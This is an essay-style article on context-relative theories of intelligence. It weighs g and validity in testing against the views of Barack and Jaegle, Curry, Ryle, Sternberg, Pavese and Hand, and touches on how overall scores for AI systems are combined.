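# Context-relative accounts of intelligence and what they mean for testing AI

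## What a context-relative account of intelligence claims

A context-relative account of intelligence holds that how intelligent someone or something is depends, at least partly, on the setting or on who is judging. The setting includes the tools, partners, institutions and task materials that a performer works with, and the standards of success that apply there. Most people, by contrast, use the word "intelligence" for a quality that a person has more or less of and carries from one situation to the next. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers defend context-relative accounts. Others, drawing on a century of mental testing, hold that individuals have a general ability. The disagreement matters in practice because schools, employers and AI developers all use scores from one setting to draw conclusions about another.

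### Mental tests and g

A typical intelligence test is a set of short tasks, such as defining words, completing a series of pictures, or picking the word that does not belong with the rest. Testers usually convert the total to a scale with an average of 100, on which about 95% of people fall between 70 and 130. Most people know the converted score as IQ.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 the scores have no linear relation, and at 1 either score predicts the other perfectly. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can predict. *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), a survey of the field for the American Psychological Association, put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about .50, so IQ predicts about a quarter of the variation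 in grades.

The central finding of the field is that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, even when the tasks look quite different. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at copying patterns with blocks. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904 and gave the name g to the statistical factor that summarises it. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that he found a general component in every one of them, which accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, and sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from knacks for particular tests, and from error, which includes having a good day.

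On the most common reading, set out in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g reflects a real attribute that varies between people and causes them to do well or badly on every test. But g could instead merely summarise the scores, as a price index summarises prices without causing them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes one such model, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. This overlap is enough to make the scores correlate, without a single general ability behind them. Deary and colleagues think g is important but say its cause is unknown. The case for treating g as an attribute of individuals therefore has to rest on more than the correlations, chiefly on how stable the scores are and what they predict.

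### Transfer and validity

Transfer means applying a skill in a different setting from the one where someone learned it or showed it on a test. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) distinguishes near transfer, between closely related subjects (studying algebra to get better at geometry), from far transfer, between loosely related ones (studying algebra to improve in Chinese). This distinction is about how closely subjects are related, but the setting can change a great deal even when the subject stays the same. For example, a child who adds on paper in a quiet room may have to add the same numbers mentally while a customer waits.

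Validity concerns whether a test score justifies conclusions about something beyond the test. Three American professional bodies in education and psychology jointly publish the rulebook for test makers, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. A construct is the characteristic a test is designed to measure, such as mathematics achievement or anxiety. In older usage, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the construct or by measuring something extra. For example, a mathematics test may require so much reading that children still learning English lose marks because of their English.

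Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later or different performance. The 2014 edition avoids this name because it treats validity as one thing with several kinds of evidence. The two older terms are still worth keeping apart. An arithmetic test full of long word problems might forecast school grades very well, since school also rewards reading, but measure arithmetic poorly.

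Under these rules, it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". A mathematics score might be good evidence that a student has mastered a curriculum but poor evidence about that student's teacher, and anyone who wants to use it for either purpose has to justify that use. So mainstream testers already accept that the meaning of a score depends on its use, which is a weaker claim than saying that intelligence itself depends on context.

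### Three assumptions behind the standard view

In the philosophical paper *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) try to state what the standard view of intelligence in psychology and AI assumes. They find three assumptions and reject all of them. The first is that intelligence is individualistic, meaning that it is a property of individual agents (an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program). The second is that it is general, meaning that it is a capacity to perform tasks in any context. The third is that it is commensurable, meaning that a single scale can measure every intelligence.

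Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences rejects fewer assumptions about intelligence than a context-relative account does. It counts musical and bodily ability alongside linguistic and logical ability, and so rejects the idea that intelligence is general. But as Curry (2021) points out in *Street Smarts*, Gardner still places each intelligence in the individual and wants a separate objective scale for each one.

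Barack and Jaegle also word the assumption of generality more strongly than most testers would accept. Neisser and colleagues began their survey by observing that a person's intellectual performance varies "on different occasions, in different domains, as judged by different criteria", and the task force behind the survey was unanimous. Someone who believes in g needs to claim only that, on average over a wide range of tasks, people who do better on one task tend to do better on others. This claim allows for many individual exceptions, and an argument against the "any context" version does not refute it.

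### Two children, two settings

An invented example shows a problem with the idea of a single scale. Two children take a written arithmetic test, then spend a morning working out prices and change at a market stall. An observer counts how many sums each child gets right in each place.

| | Written test | Market stall | Overall, equal weights | Overall, 60% weight on the written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
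| Child A | 90% | 40% | 65 | 70 |
| Child B | 50% | 85% | 67.5 | 64 |

A rank reversal occurs when one agent beats another in one setting and loses to it in a second, as when child A beats child B at arithmetic on paper but loses at the market stall. Something close to this happens in practice. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) compared Indian children who work in markets with children who are only at school. The schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them could solve an applied market problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

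Which of the invented children is better at arithmetic overall depends on how much weight the written test gets. With equal weights, B scores higher, 67.5 to 65. With 60% of the weight on the written test, A scores higher, 70 to 64, even though neither child's answers have changed. The order flips when the written test carries 45/85 of the weight, or about 53%, so someone who thinks paper arithmetic is slightly more important would rank the children in the opposite order from someone who thinks the two kinds of arithmetic are equally important.

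Equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking they produce depends on how hard each test happens to be. Suppose the observer doubles the length of the stall test by adding easy sums that both children get right. A's stall score rises to 70% and B's to 92.5%. With equal weights, A now leads by 80 to 71.25, although neither child's skills have changed.

Averaging is one of several ways to combine scores. Ranking the children by their worst result puts B first (50 against 40), while ranking them by their best puts A first (90 against 85). Researchers who score AI systems face the same choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which borrows a model of human abilities to assess progress towards artificial general intelligence, plots AI models' overall scores under a range of rules for combining separate abilities. It assumes that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a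 person's overall functioning.

One proposed way around this dependence on context is to sum an agent's results over all the environments it could be in. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses such a proposal and objects that no one can run every test, so the environments sampled will differ from those in the real world. A plain sum also gives every listed environment the same weight, and someone has to choose which environments to list.

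Overall scores can still be useful. If A had beaten B in both places, A would come out ahead under any set of positive weights. Where ranks do reverse, the weights can be chosen to suit a purpose. A shopkeeper hiring for Saturday mornings, for example, has good reason to look mainly at the stall. Defenders of g also reply that the weights in a g score come from the data, since tests that correlate more strongly with the rest count for more. Someone still has to choose the tests, although Deary and colleagues report that two different and varied batteries produce much the same ranking of people. Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons on a named task, or under a stated rule for combining tasks, but deny that one ranking follows from the performances alone.

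A reversal between two individuals may also be luck, since one morning at one stall is a small sample. The *Validity* chapter describes a similar problem in employment testing, where the correlation between a hiring test and job performance varies a good deal from one workplace to another. In some fields, much of that variation may come from small samples and other statistical artefacts.

### Four claims that people run together

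Suppose the reversal is real and child A reliably does badly at the stall. People who say that intelligence "depends on context" might mean any of four things by it:

- Scores depend on the setting, though the ability does not.
- An ability shows itself only in suitable settings.
- The ability belongs to the agent and the setting together.
- What counts as intelligence depends on who is judging.

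Few people dispute that scores vary with the setting. Neisser and colleagues cite a study by Robert Serpell, who asked Zambian and English children to reproduce patterns in three materials. The Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to, and the English children did better with pencil and paper. The two groups did equally well with clay. An examiner who used only pencil and paper would have wrongly concluded that the English children were better at copying patterns. Testers treat this as a fault in the measurement and correct for it by changing the materials. Child A's 40% might reflect the same kind of fault if it was caused by shyness with customers.

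The disagreement starts with the other half of that claim, that the ability stays the same while the scores change. Barack and Jaegle use very similar facts, such as anxiety about a test or an unfamiliar way of entering answers, to support their much stronger view. Evidence that scores change between settings fits both views, so it cannot show which is right.

There is also little dispute that an ability needs the right surroundings to show itself. Barack and Jaegle raise this point as an objection to their own view. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and can do so only if carbon dioxide is present, yet the carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Similarly, child B's talent for calculating prices may need prices to work on and still be entirely B's own. A test score of zero in an unsuitable setting is therefore poor evidence that the ability is missing. But a person can accept this, and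 accept that scores vary with the materials, while keeping all three standard assumptions. An account is context-relative only if it makes the intelligence itself, not just its display or measurement, depend on the setting or the judge.

Barack and Jaegle hold that the ability belongs to an agent-in-context, which is the agent plus the parts of its setting that it needs for a given type of task. On their view, it is B-at-the-stall that scores 85%, and "B is good at arithmetic" is shorthand for a statement about that larger system. Their argument depends on how to decide which system a disposition belongs to. They insist that the thesis is about what in the world is intelligent, not about the meaning of the word or the methods of testers.

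The difference from the plant changes which questions make sense. If the stall only reveals an ability that B has anyway, then there is a fact about how good B is in general, and a better test would measure it more accurately. If the ability belongs to the system of B at the stall, then moving B into a classroom produces a different system, and "how good is B?" has no answer until someone names a setting. This second claim is controversial, and people who believe in g have good reason to resist it.

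The claim about judges is also controversial, and it is independent of the claim about agents and settings. Curry holds that to call someone intelligent, in the everyday sense, is to say that they are better than most at the kinds of intellectual problem the speaker thinks worth solving. Curry imagines a child from Usenge, a village in Kenya. A teacher from San Jose thinks the child unintelligent, while the child's uncle thinks the child smart. According to Curry, neither is wrong. Curry regards the child's skills as real and the same whoever is looking, but whether they count as intelligence depends on the judge. So a person could agree with Curry and still locate every skill inside the child. Barack and Jaegle, conversely, deny that their view makes intelligence subjective. Someone has to set the level at which a performance counts as success, they argue, but there may be objective reasons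 for setting it there.

Curry limits the thesis to everyday attributions and stays officially neutral about what g measures. Even so, the claim that communities have different ideas of intelligence is much easier to accept than the claim that the teacher and the uncle are both right. A critic could reply that the teacher and the uncle are using one word for two qualities, so each may be right about a different one and neither judgment is relative to anyone.

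## Intelligence as skill at problems a community thinks worth solving

Curry's claim about judges combines an idea from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle with one from the American psychologist Robert Sternberg. In the 1940s Ryle argued that to call people intelligent is to describe how well they do things, not a mechanism inside them. Sternberg later added that cultures differ on which things are worth doing well.

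### Intelligence as a way of doing things

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked what he took to be the prevailing doctrine, that intelligence is a special faculty for considering propositions and that an action is intelligent only because an act of thinking accompanies and steers it. On this view, a good cook is intelligent because she first goes over a rule about eggs in her head and then follows it.

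Ryle's main objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. Thinking about a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act had to follow an intelligent act of thinking, that thinking would have to follow another, and nobody could ever begin.

He illustrates this with two chess players. The clever one tells the stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the stupid one memorises them all. The stupid one may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he could misapply that one too. Knowing how to play chess is therefore different from knowing a lot of truths about chess.

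On Ryle's own view, doing something intelligently means doing one thing in a certain way, much as dancing gracefully adds no movements to the dance. Someone who regularly acts in this way has "a certain dispositional excellence". A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way under the right conditions, as glass tends to break when something hits it. We can therefore find out whether someone is clever at chess by watching them play.

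Ryle did not count every reliable performance as intelligent. A trainer can drill a circus seal to do complicated tricks, but the seal does them blindly. A recruit who learns to read maps also learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them, so he can then teach himself.

For Ryle, the standards of good performance belong to the activity, so a game of chess can be played well whether or not an onlooker cares about chess. His account allows for many kinds of intelligence, and by 1974 he thought the question "How intelligent is he?" was too general to answer. But his account does not make intelligence relative to a culture or a judge.

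### What different communities call intelligent

Sternberg brought in culture. In a definition from 2004, he and Elena Grigorenko describe intelligence as the ability to succeed in life by one's own standards, within one's own culture. Sternberg calls this "successful intelligence". The main evidence for it is that people's ideas of intelligence vary along with their ideas of success. Curry reviews this research and gives several examples:

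- Among parents of schoolchildren in the United States, white and Asian parents who stressed success at school tended to think of intelligence as mainly analytical. Latino parents who stressed success with other people tended to think of it as mainly social competence.
- The Chewa people of Zambia regard obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence, according to studies by Robert Serpell, who also ran the pattern-copying experiment with wire and clay.
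- The Luo people of Kenya have four separate terms, for intelligence based on knowledge, on respect, on practice and on initiative.
- In Usenge, where Sternberg and Grigorenko studied children's knowledge of herbal medicines, many families do not particularly value Western schooling. Some people refuse to take bookish children as apprentices, and parents press promising children to leave school and learn a trade.

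These findings are about what people call intelligent, so they cannot show by themselves that every community is right. They also depend on translation. A researcher who reports that the Chewa have a different idea of intelligence has already decided that a certain Chewa word means "intelligence" rather than, for example, "good character". Likewise, the four Luo terms might name four kinds of intelligence, or one kind and three other virtues.

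In *Adaptive Intelligence*, Sternberg (2021) goes further and describes intelligence as an interaction of person, task and situation. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the invented example of the two children, child A's advantage over child B depends on where they do their arithmetic, so child and place interact. Sternberg concludes that psychologists should interpret conventional test scores more modestly, because they have no tests that vary the situation. He also admits that situations are hard to sample.

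Sternberg's 2004 definition makes the standard of success relative but allows the ability to lie wholly within the person, which his later formula does not. *Intelligence Does Not Inhere Within the Individual* (2022) contrasts the later formula with the traditional view that intelligence is a partly heritable trait and that a person's standing relative to others stays fairly stable throughout life. But a trait only has to show itself on average, so interactions do not rule one out.

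It is also unclear how much Sternberg thinks cultures differ. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, a systematic review from an African perspective, points out that he has called the processes of intelligence universal and said that only their manifestations differ. But he also co-wrote the Luo study, which rejected the assumption that tests engage the same mental "machinery" in every culture. Curry's reading partly reconciles these positions, since shared processes might produce many abilities and cultures might differ over which of them are intelligence. It still does not fit the Luo study's claim that the processes differ too.

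### A real skill and a relative label

Sternberg has written that intelligence "really is nothing in particular", since people invented the idea to explain why some of them do better than others at certain tasks. Curry agrees that people invented the idea but thinks it refers to something real. Curry's argument relies on an observation by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a student of Ryle's, that people predict each other's behaviour by treating each other as agents with beliefs, desires and some rationality. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Some patterns in behaviour are visible only to someone who takes this stance, but Dennett held that they are "real patterns", which exist whether or not anyone notices them.

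Curry applies this to intelligence roughly as follows. A child has certain dispositions, such as a tendency to pick the right remedy for an illness. A judge has a mental model of an intelligent person, which includes the problems such a person can solve. The judge compares the child with the model. If the child solves those problems better than most of her peers, she is intelligent relative to that model.

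A dandelion has the same roots and leaves whoever looks at it, but it is a weed only relative to a gardener who does not want it there. Similarly, the Usenge child's skill with remedies is a form of intelligence under the uncle's model but not under the teacher's. Curry allows the standards of any judge, including a stranger, whereas Sternberg's definition uses those of the person being assessed.

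Judges can still make mistakes. If the uncle thinks the child knows her remedies but she keeps choosing the wrong ones, he is wrong by his own standard. A model also counts as a model of intelligence only if it is about how good people are, compared with others, at solving intellectual problems.

Within that limit, a model might be thin and include only abstract reasoning, or thick and also include true beliefs, sensible desires and certain personality traits. The uncle's model might require true beliefs about herbal remedies and the nerve to act on them in an emergency.

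Like Ryle, Curry denies that everyday talk of intelligence is about an inner mechanism. One of Curry's arguments is that people's models of intelligence differ so much that they are unlikely to all be about the same component of the mind. This argument is weak on its own, because people have also had many different ideas about fever, and a thermometer still measures one thing. Curry's better argument is that "intelligent" is a term of praise. It means thinking well, and thinking can only be good by some standard. Curry accepts that working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, could lie behind every ability that anyone has ever called intelligent, but denies that this would be what makes those abilities intelligence.

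### What IQ tests measure on this view

*Street Smarts* is officially neutral about g. In *On IQ and other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*, Curry (2025) accepts that IQ tests measure a real pattern, a cluster of analytical abilities that go together, but thinks this pattern is narrower than general intelligence and is not a working part of the mind that causes people to do well. Curry acknowledges that this last claim is controversial. An earlier paper, *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021), described g as a simplified model that connects one everyday kind of intelligence with the brain and cognitive mechanisms behind it.

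Curry's argument that IQ is narrow is partly historical. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon invented the IQ test in France to find children who needed extra help at school. They thought the choice of tasks mattered little as long as there were many. Later test makers dropped tasks that correlated poorly with the rest, and took the stronger correlations among the remaining tasks as a sign that they were measuring general intelligence more purely. Curry objects that dropping those tasks was bound to raise the average correlation.

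This is a fair objection to that inference, but it does not explain why scores on so many different mental tasks correlate, a pattern Spearman found before any of this selection took place.

Some test makers describe their tests as "culture fair" because the puzzles require no special knowledge. Curry compares these tests to a basketball free-throw contest. Almost anyone can throw a ball at a hoop, but Lithuanians get more practice than Norwegians, so the contest would be a poor way to decide which country has the better athletes. Curry acknowledges that a defender of the tests could reply that analytical skill, unlike free-throw shooting, is worth having everywhere. The disagreement is then about which problems are worth solving.

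Tests can also change what a community values. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, with the largest gains in areas such as analogies, logic and pattern matching. Curry accepts the psychologist James Flynn's explanation that industrial societies came to value and practise these kinds of thinking, but adds that the tests contributed. On Curry's account, schools and employers used the scores, so people came to equate intelligence with IQ and worked on the abilities needed to score well.

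### Are theoretical skills more intelligent than practical ones?

Curry's definition refers to "intellectual" problems. A carpenter hanging a door solves a problem too, but intelligence tests contain nothing like it. In *Intelligence Socialism*, Pavese uses "elitism" for the view that theoretical or intellectual skills, such as mathematics and chess, have a special connection to intelligence, and "socialism" for the opposite view, that these skills do not differ in principle from bodily ones such as carpentry or football. A socialist can still say that some skills take more intelligence than others, and can even believe in general intelligence.

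Pavese starts with behaviour, which many philosophers and cognitive scientists count as intelligent if it aims at a goal, adjusts to new circumstances and improves with experience. Skilled bodily behaviour does all three. For example, one study found that factory cigar rollers were still getting faster after seven years and more than ten million cigars. Experienced potters adapt to new shapes and techniques better than less skilled ones.

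This is a low bar. Philosophers have imagined a machine that looks up a stored response to every possible input. It might pass the test without being intelligent at all. So Pavese adds that similar effects usually have similar causes, which suggests that similar mental processes lie behind both kinds of skill. She then answers a series of arguments for elitism:

| Argument for ranking theoretical skills higher | Pavese's reply |
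|---|---|
| They consist of thinking. | Dancers and weightlifters also build endless new sequences from a few basic moves, which suggests a process much like thinking. |
| They need conscious, flexible thought. | Athletes constantly face new conditions. Dick Fosbury reasoned his way to a new high-jump technique over about five years. |
| The thinker stays in control. | Mathematicians often put a problem aside, and the answer comes to them later. |
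| They need more knowledge. | A patient with severe amnesia learned to trace a star in a mirror, but at each trial he needed a reminder of what the pen and mirror were. |
| They are more abstract. | Abstraction simplifies a problem. Handling a concrete case in full detail can take more computation. |
| They are harder. | Even most professional footballers find some moves too difficult, and engineers find some motor skills harder to program than chess. |
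| They owe less to the body. | Mood, sleep and diet affect mental work too. |
| Only humans have them. | Humans also excel at skills that other animals share, such as using tools. |

The replies about difficulty and the body are convincing, but the reply about thinking is weaker. It relies on the fact that skilled actions have a hierarchical structure, with small steps inside larger ones, as sentences do. Pavese says that any complex action has this structure, including making coffee, so the structure cannot show that dancing takes as much intelligence as mathematics.

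Pavese herself raises a different problem with the Fosbury case, which is that he could have done his reasoning between jumps. She answers that almost every competition brings surprises, and that only conscious thought is flexible enough to deal with them. Someone who believes that trained bodies can adapt without conscious thought will reject the second claim. Overall, Pavese gives elitists good reason to defend a ranking they usually take for granted, but she does not show that the two kinds of skill are equal.

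Pavese's argument also differs from Curry's in that it does not depend on a judge. If she is right, a skilled potter's work is intelligent even in a community that looks down on potters, and people there who deny it are mistaken. She also thinks Sternberg's theory is too narrow, because his "practical intelligence" covers organisational, managerial and social skills but leaves out dancing, athletics and work with the hands.

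### Hand's alternative: how easily people learn

Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, rejects the approach that began with Ryle. Hand argues that English speakers ordinarily use "intelligent" to mean having an aptitude for "theory-intensive activities". An aptitude is how easily a person learns something, as distinct from a competence, which is what the person can already do. "Theory" covers plans, strategies, explanations, excuses and stories as well as scientific theories. Medicine, chess and history are theory-intensive because they constantly involve producing, judging and applying theories in this broad sense. Some sports and routine jobs involve much less of this.

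Hand takes Ryle to equate intelligence with competence in an activity, and makes three objections. First, people ask what a competent person is competent at, but it would be odd to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at. Second, a person can show either one without the other. Someone who learns calculus only after years of struggle is competent but has not shown much intelligence, while a child's first attempts can be brilliant before she has understood the subject. Third, if intelligence were competence, every beginner would be stupid, but Hand points out that not knowing how to play chess does not make a person stupid, or even a stupid chess player.

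Ryle's contrast between drill and training answers part of this. His intelligent performer notices mistakes and learns from them, so his account already includes learning. By Ryle's standard, a beginner who does this well is not stupid, even if their results are still poor. Curry can go further. On Curry's view, intelligence is always a comparison with other people, and many people's models include learning new kinds of problem quickly. A judge can therefore call someone intelligent without naming an activity, because the judge's general model already covers a range of problems.

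Neither reply fully deals with the first objection. English speakers do use "intelligent" for a general quality of a person, which conflicts with Ryle's view that the general question has no answer. Hand's evidence that such a quality exists is everyday experience of school, where some pupils learn all theoretical subjects easily. Hand grants that other pupils are good at history but hopeless at mathematics, and that the scale of high to low intelligence does not fit them.

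Pavese replies to Hand that usage does not settle the matter, because if the same kinds of mental process lie behind bodily and theoretical skills, a word that covers both marks a more natural category. This reply depends on her weaker arguments about shared processes. Curry could reply more simply that Hand has described one community's model of intelligence, that of English speakers.

But Hand's analysis also suggests a different verdict on the child from Usenge. Suppose she quickly learns which remedy suits which illness and can explain why. Diagnosis and explanation are theory-intensive, so she shows intelligence in Hand's sense. If the teacher calls her unintelligent because her English vocabulary is small, the teacher has missed this evidence. Some apparent conflicts between standards may come from mistakes of this kind.

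### Is obedience a form of intelligence?

If intelligence is skill at whatever a community values, then obedience seems to count as intelligence wherever people value it. Hand makes a related objection to Gardner, who defined intelligence partly as an ability to solve problems that some culture values. People can sensibly say that someone without much intelligence contributed something valuable to society, but this would make no sense under Gardner's definition.

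Curry's definition does not count strength or beauty as intelligence, even where a community prizes them, because neither is skill at solving intellectual problems. The Chewa idea of intelligence is a harder case because it includes cooperation. One defence is that cooperation takes skill, since a child on an errand may have to work out what an adult really wants and what to do when the shop is shut. On this defence, only sensible cooperation counts as intelligence, and someone who praised mere docility as intelligence would be wrong in any culture.

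The other defence relies on thick models, which can include desires and personality traits. A judge could then include willingness to obey in the model directly. This makes the view much less plausible, since almost any admired trait could count as intelligence in the same way, and the requirement of problem-solving would rule out little. The first defence is better, but it makes Curry's relativism more limited than it first appears, because judges can choose which problems matter but cannot count a trait as intelligence if it solves none of them.

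### Can intelligence explain success?

People often explain success by intelligence, for example by saying that someone's business did well because she is clever. If "clever" just meant "successful", this would explain nothing. Sternberg's definition comes close to having this problem, because it makes intelligence the ability to succeed in life. The ability differs from success, since an able person can be unlucky. But if success is the only evidence of the ability, then the ability doesn't explain the success.

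Intelligence can explain more under Curry's version. It is skill at solving certain problems, and success in life is a further result that this skill makes more likely. An observer can check how well people solve the problems and, separately, how their lives go. The two will not always match, since some good problem-solvers will fail because of illness or poverty and some bad ones will inherit a fortune. So saying that a woman succeeded because she is clever rules out other explanations, such as luck or family connections, though it does not reveal how her mind works.

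Curry raises a similar worry about IQ. Scores predict education, income and job complexity. Defenders of the tests, including Linda Gottfredson, a critic of Sternberg, treat this as evidence that the scores matter. But test makers dropped tests that did not correlate well enough with success, and schools, universities and employers then used scores to decide whom to admit or hire. Curry argues that the correlation therefore results partly from how people built and used the tests.

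The predictions still have value. Test makers kept the tasks that predicted success, which they could do only because some tasks did predict it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought back its admissions test requirement after the COVID-19 pandemic because the scores helped it predict how students would do there. The use of scores in selection is a more serious problem, because where high scores bring people opportunities, those opportunities account for some of the link between scores and success.

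### Can two judges disagree?

Curry holds that the teacher and the uncle are both right about the child, so on his view they do not contradict each other. This counts against the view, since the uncle would probably think he was rejecting what the teacher said.

The uncle and a neighbour who shares his model can still disagree about how well the child treats fevers, and they can settle it by watching her. The uncle and the teacher can also disagree about which problems are worth solving. This matters because calling a child clever affects what adults do with her. The uncle may want to find her an apprenticeship, while the teacher wants to keep her in school. Curry can treat this as a real dispute about how the child should spend the next few years. Hand would add that they may also disagree about a matter of fact, how easily she learns, and that neither can settle it by looking only at what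 she already knows.

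## Intelligence as a property of an agent together with its setting

Curry leaves the Usenge child's skill with remedies inside the child. Barack and Jaegle would assign it to an agent-in-context, here the child together with the herbs and whatever else the treatment requires. Their argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
2. If a system has a disposition, some statement of the form "if this happened to the system, it would respond in that way" is true of it.
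3. A system that blocks its own response therefore does not have the disposition.
4. Agents without a suitable setting generally cannot perform the tasks.
5. So the disposition belongs to the agent and the relevant parts of its setting together.

### Intelligence as a disposition

Ryle had already called intelligence a disposition. Barack and Jaegle do so because intelligence involves potential, since a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen. They deny that intelligence is a particular mechanism, because two people with very different brains might be equally good at a task, and so might a person and an artificial neural network.

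On this account, an agent can have a disposition to do something even if it does it badly. Someone whose pancakes are barely edible still has some disposition to make pancakes, whereas a rock has no disposition to play tennis in any circumstances. Above this minimum, the strength of the disposition depends on how often or how well the agent succeeds.

This definition depends only on results, so even Ryle's circus seal would count as intelligent. Barack and Jaegle's "intelligence" is therefore closer to what most people call competence. Competence is easier to attribute to an agent together with its surroundings, because a notebook can contribute to a good result even though it cannot notice a mistake.

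### Which system has the disposition?

Barack and Jaegle use the example of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket to show how a whole can have a disposition that its parts lack. Connected in a circuit, the three are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. The battery can produce a current, the wire can conduct one and the socket can pass one on, but no part can light a bulb by itself, and neither can any two together. The smallest system with the disposition is therefore the complete circuit.

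This result depends on what counts as the trigger. Barack and Jaegle treat screwing in the bulb as the trigger and the wire as part of the system. But the battery is also disposed to light a bulb when a wire and a socket connect the two. Philosophers often specify a disposition by both its trigger and its response (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). Specified this way, the battery's disposition differs from the circuit's, and there is no need to decide whether the battery or the circuit really lights bulbs. With people, too, a notebook or a street can be counted as part of the trigger or part of the system.

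### Systems that block themselves

The claim that a disposition implies a true "if" statement faces a well-known difficulty. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it. Although live, the wire would not conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. Martin called such a device a fink. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to harden it if anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis still counts it as fragile because in itself it is exactly like every other glass from the same production line.

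Barack and Jaegle reply that the "if" statement should be about things as they actually are. Ordinary glasses have no sorcerers guarding them, and they break when struck. A fink changes the system by adding something to it or taking something away.

They then define an autofink as a system that is its own fink, and argue that none can exist. Suppose a system is disposed to respond in a certain way, but one of its own parts always prevents the response. Then the system, as it actually is, would not respond, yet having the disposition implies that it would. So either the system does not have the disposition, or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

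Not every philosopher accepts this. A robot might carry enough charge to kill but have a built-in switch that disconnects its battery whenever a person touches it. Removing the switch would make the robot deadly without adding anything to it, which suggests that it was disposed to electrocute people all along and that one of its own parts was blocking the disposition. Randolph Clarke accepts that objects can contain such parts, called finks, while Sungho Choi denies it, so Barack and Jaegle's proof relies on one side of an open dispute.

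The bigger problem is how Barack and Jaegle apply the test. They hold that every agent, taken alone, is an autofink, because agents generally need parts of their context to perform tasks. But a tool is not part of the agent, so if a missing tool causes the failure, the obstacle is outside the agent and is an ordinary fink. One of their own examples supports this reading. A person may be disposed to stay awake after a cup of coffee but will not stay awake without oxygen. They treat the lack of oxygen as a fink, so the person still has the disposition. By the same reasoning, an agent without its tools could still have its ability.

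### Otto, Notto and Wotto

Barack and Jaegle's main cases are three men with Alzheimer's disease who are trying to find their way:

- Otto has no aids and wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He takes wrong turns and has to backtrack, but the streets form a regular grid, so he gets there eventually.
- Notto makes the same kind of journey with a notebook that tells him where to go, and is much quicker.
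- Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods. He has no grid to follow and can only wander at random, so he never finds his car.

Otto and Notto perform differently because of their surroundings. Barack and Jaegle conclude that in Notto's case the notebook is part of the system that navigates, and that in Otto's case the system is Otto-in-Manhattan.

Whether the notebook belongs to the system depends on the standard of success. If a man in Manhattan only has to reach his destination eventually, he can navigate without a notebook, and the smallest system that passes the test doesn't include it. If he has to arrive within the hour, the notebook may be essential. This dependence is reasonable for an ability, but it means the boundary of the intelligent system moves whenever someone changes the pass mark.

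Barack and Jaegle also treat Manhattan in two different ways. They first say that Otto passes the test because he would navigate if someone placed him in Manhattan, which makes the city part of the trigger and the ability Otto's. Later they say that Otto without Manhattan is an autofink, which makes the city part of the system.

If needing the street grid makes the grid part of Otto's ability, then needing a hammer to break a glass seems to make the hammer part of the glass's fragility. Barack and Jaegle can answer that the hammer blow only triggers the breaking. But then arriving in Manhattan can be a trigger for Otto's ability too. Without an independent way to separate triggers from parts, the test counts triggers as parts.

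### The extended mind and ship navigation

Otto comes from an older argument in *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers. Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art and looks up its address, on 53rd Street, in a notebook he always carries. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers the address. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, since his notebook plays the same role in his life as memory plays in hers.

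Their general principle is that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. They support it with research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio on Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit as well as to put them in place, so pressing the button replaces some mental rotation.

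Clark and Chalmers do not count every useful object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can reach it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this matters. Conditions like these are one answer to the worry about "cognitive bloat", that the mind would otherwise spread to every useful object. Kirchhoff (2014), in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that appeals to similar function either run into this problem or fail to settle how closely the inner and outer functions have to match.

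The two arguments also have different consequences for testing. Clark and Chalmers treat Otto himself as an extended system of body and notebook, and he takes both wherever he goes. They have some sympathy for the objection that real cognitive resources must be portable, and answer that a notebook or calculator can be portable too. A believer in general ability could accept all this and let Otto bring his notebook to the test. Barack and Jaegle's larger system includes the streets of Manhattan, which nobody can bring to a test, so that system breaks up when the agent leaves.

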